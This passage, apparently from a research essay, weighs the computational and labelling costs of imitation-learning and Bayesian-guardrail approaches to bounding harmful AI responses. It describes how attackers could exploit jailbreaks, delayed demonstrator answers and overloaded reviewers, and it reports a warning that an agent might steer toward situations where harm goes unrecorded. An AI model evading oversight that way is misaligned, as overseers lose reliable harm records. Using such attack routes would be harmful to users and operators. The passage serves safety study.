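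Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that, even with random prompts, training on log loss can give a squared error that grows in proportion to the length of the response if the demonstrator is outside the model class. The error doesn't depend on length if the demonstrator is in the class. For example, if the best available model has a squared error of 0.0001, training on 1,000-token responses might produce a model with a squared error on the order of 0.1.

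A different estimator avoids this growth in principle, but is computationally impractical. Rohatgi and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can come close to matching it, even for a simple class of language models. Access to an expert may not solve the problem either. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a learner that can ask how valuable an expert considers each action. If the expert's policy is outside the learner's class, these questions don't improve the statistical guarantee.

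### Computing the predictions

An exact mixture over 2^1000 hypotheses would need a prediction from each one for every prompt. The optimal algorithm of Liu and colleagues needs even more computation because it also considers every possible future. With 100 rounds left and two possible responses per round, each tree of prompts has about 10³⁰ possible response sequences, and the algorithm has to find the worst tree. Liu and colleagues call more efficient algorithms with provable guarantees an important goal for future work.

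The conservative imitator needs predictions only from the hypotheses it keeps, and it keeps at most 1/α of them. This cap doesn't matter in the restaurant simulation, which has only 531,441 policies. But if w = 2^(−1000), α would have to be smaller than w, so the cap would exceed 2^1000. The learner must also find the hypotheses with the highest weights, and ordinary training produces a single network without identifying plausible alternatives.

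Starting with a long period of demonstrations could help. Cohen and colleagues argue that if a large share of the hypotheses disagree with the demonstrator early on, the weight of the true policy rises quickly, and the higher weight can then serve as w. But ordinary demonstrations can't eliminate a hypothesis that differs from the demonstrator only on a jailbreak nobody has tried. The adversary will look for prompts on which the surviving hypotheses disagree.

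A developer might train several networks and treat them as the plausible hypotheses. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues say this may be a step in the right direction. But where catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse it without a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities. Networks trained on the same data may all give the same wrong answer to a new attack with high confidence, so the imitator wouldn't ask for help.

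### Supplying the demonstrator's answers

The mixture's guarantee requires that the demonstrator answer every prompt. If one person can write 100 careful answers a day, a service with a billion prompts a day would need 10 million people. The service could then send users those people's answers instead of the model's.

Random checks reduce the work. Suppose that after each prompt arrives, the service decides with probability r to obtain the demonstrator's answer, and the adversary can't predict the decision. The regret bound applies to the checked rounds. Each round has the same chance of being checked, whatever its excess, so the expected total excess over all rounds is at most

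ln(1/w) / r

Checking 1% of prompts raises the limit on forbidden responses from 693 to about 69,300. A service that receives a billion prompts a day would still need to check 10 million of them.

Delay similarly raises the limit. If each answer arrives k prompts late, a service can run k separate learners in turn, so that each gets its answer before its next prompt. The limit then becomes k · ln(1/w), which is 693 million for a delay of a million prompts. An attacker who finds a prompt that produces a bad response can repeat it until the demonstrator's first answer arrives.

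The conservative imitator decides when to ask the demonstrators for an answer, but it must wait for that answer before responding. As with human review of doubtful prompts, an attacker could overwhelm the demonstrators by sending prompts on which the hypotheses disagree. The demonstrators must also respond safely to those prompts. If a persuasive story tricks a demonstrator into writing a harmful answer, that answer becomes part of the behavior the model learns to imitate.

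*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) applies similar caution to predictions of harm, which could reduce the need for demonstrations. It bounds the true probability of harm using a theory of the world that is both plausible, given enough data, and pessimistic about the proposed action. A guardrail could block an action when this bound is too high. The method instead needs reliable records of past harm. The paper warns that if the records can miss some harms, an agent might steer toward situations where harm goes unrecorded.
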